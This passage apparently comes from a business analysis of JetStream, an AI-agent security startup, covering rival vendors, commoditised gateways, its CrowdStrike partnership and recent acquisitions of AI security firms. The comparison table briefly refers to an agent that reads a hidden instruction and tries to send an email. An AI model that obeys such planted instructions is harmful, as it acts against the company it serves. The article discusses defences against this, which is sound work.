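| JetStream | Keys, tool calls and approved workflows | Gateway, with records from other systems | When the agent tries to send the email |
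| CrowdStrike AIDR | Exchanges between people, agents and models | Devices and connections to AI services | When the agent reads the hidden instruction |
| Microsoft | Agents' accounts and access | Login system and gateway | Before the attack, by limiting access |
| Reco | Agents' reach and permissions | Graph of a company's applications and identities | Before the attack, by exposing risky access |
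| Arcjet | Agents doing live work | Production systems | While the agent runs |

These are differences of emphasis, since JetStream also detects and maps, and CrowdStrike also blocks. No known public test has run all five against the same attacks, so the table can't show which works best. A large company might sensibly buy two that cover different stages, though it would then have to review two sets of alerts.

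### When everyone has a gateway

JetStream's gateway is no longer unusual. In its September announcement of Clearance, the company called gateways "commodity infrastructure", meaning a basic product available from many suppliers. It said that Rippling, Ramp, Databricks, Microsoft and IBM had released gateways in the previous three months, and that LiteLLM, Portkey and Kong already had them. It also noted that Anthropic recommends that businesses control its programming agent, Claude Code, through a gateway.

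This is a frank admission from a company that sells a gateway, but it also serves JetStream's sales pitch. If customers can get the checkpoint cheaply elsewhere, JetStream needs to charge for what happens at the checkpoint. The company says ordinary gateways direct traffic, store repeated answers and limit how often agents make requests, while Clearance decides whether an action should happen. It also argues that "detection and authorization are different jobs" to distinguish itself from security products that watch for attacks.

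The difference gives JetStream only limited protection from competitors. A gateway that limits how many requests an agent can make per minute can also block requests for the wrong tool, if its maker adds the rules. IBM already has both a gateway and, through its subsidiary HashiCorp, Vault software that can authorize each request an agent makes.

The knowledge behind the decision may be harder to copy. To refuse the right email, the software needs a record of what the support agent is for, who owns it and which addresses are acceptable. A customer that has spent a year approving Blueprints for 90 agents would have to rebuild much of that record to switch suppliers. This could protect JetStream's business, but it also gives customers a reason to ask early whether they can export their Blueprints in a form another product can read.

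### CrowdStrike as partner and rival

CrowdStrike gives JetStream access to customers as well as money. In September, JetStream demonstrated Clearance at Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's annual conference in Las Vegas, and CrowdStrike included it in a new AI partner program. For a company of JetStream's size, an introduction to Falcon's customers could be worth more than the fund's investment.

JetStream describes its products and CrowdStrike's as layers designed to work together, in which software like CrowdStrike's handles detection and response and Clearance handles authorization. That division suits JetStream, which depends on CrowdStrike's goodwill, but CrowdStrike may not keep to it. In January 2026, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy SGNL, an authorization company that grants and withdraws access in real time for people, software and AI agents.

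This doesn't mean that CrowdStrike plans to push JetStream aside, since large security companies often work with start-ups that fill gaps in their products, even where the products overlap. But JetStream has little control over how long the gap in CrowdStrike's products remains. It could reduce the risk by selling to customers who use Microsoft's or SentinelOne's security software instead of Falcon, and by relying on resellers such as GuidePoint, which have no reason to favour CrowdStrike if a customer wants something else.

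### The prospect of a sale

Large security companies have been buying young AI security firms since 2025, often within a few years of their founding. These are some of the deals, with prices that come mostly from press reports and not from the buyers:

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Price | What it sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Control of employees' AI use |
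| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Protection for AI applications |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Testing and filtering of AI models |
| January 2026 | CrowdStrike | SGNL | $740 million | Real-time access control |
| February 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi Security | About $400 million | Control of software and AI tools on devices |
| July 2026 | Cyera | Oasis Security | $1 billion | Security for non-human identities and agents |

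Pangea's technology became part of AIDR, and Koi found the altered Postmark connector. Okta also agreed in July to buy Permiso. The deals show that large companies want these capabilities, which is good for JetStream's value. They also mean that JetStream increasingly competes with start-ups' technology backed by much larger sales forces.

JetStream's founders told Alspach that they are not looking for a quick sale. "We wanted to build something foundational, something lasting," Phipps said. They were speaking to a publication for resellers, who would hesitate to train staff on a product that another company might soon buy and absorb. The founders may well mean it, but they have often seen such companies sold. SentinelOne bought Vissamsetty's Attivo, and Wiz bought Dazz, one of Phipps's former employers, in late 2024.

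The investors have a reason to wait too. If they own 20% of JetStream, as in the earlier illustration, a sale at the table's median price of $330 million would bring them $66 million, less than twice what they put in. The founders and staff, with the other 80%, would share $264 million. An offer that disappoints Redpoint could therefore be very attractive to the people who run the company, especially if sales slow or the money starts to run out.

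Who bought JetStream would matter more to customers than the price. If Microsoft or an AI lab did, the supplier meant to check the big platforms would belong to one of them. If CrowdStrike did, customers who use Falcon might get a better-connected product, but those who use a rival might wonder how long their version would keep improving. A company that chooses JetStream for its independence should ask for the right to leave with its Blueprints and records if the owner changes.
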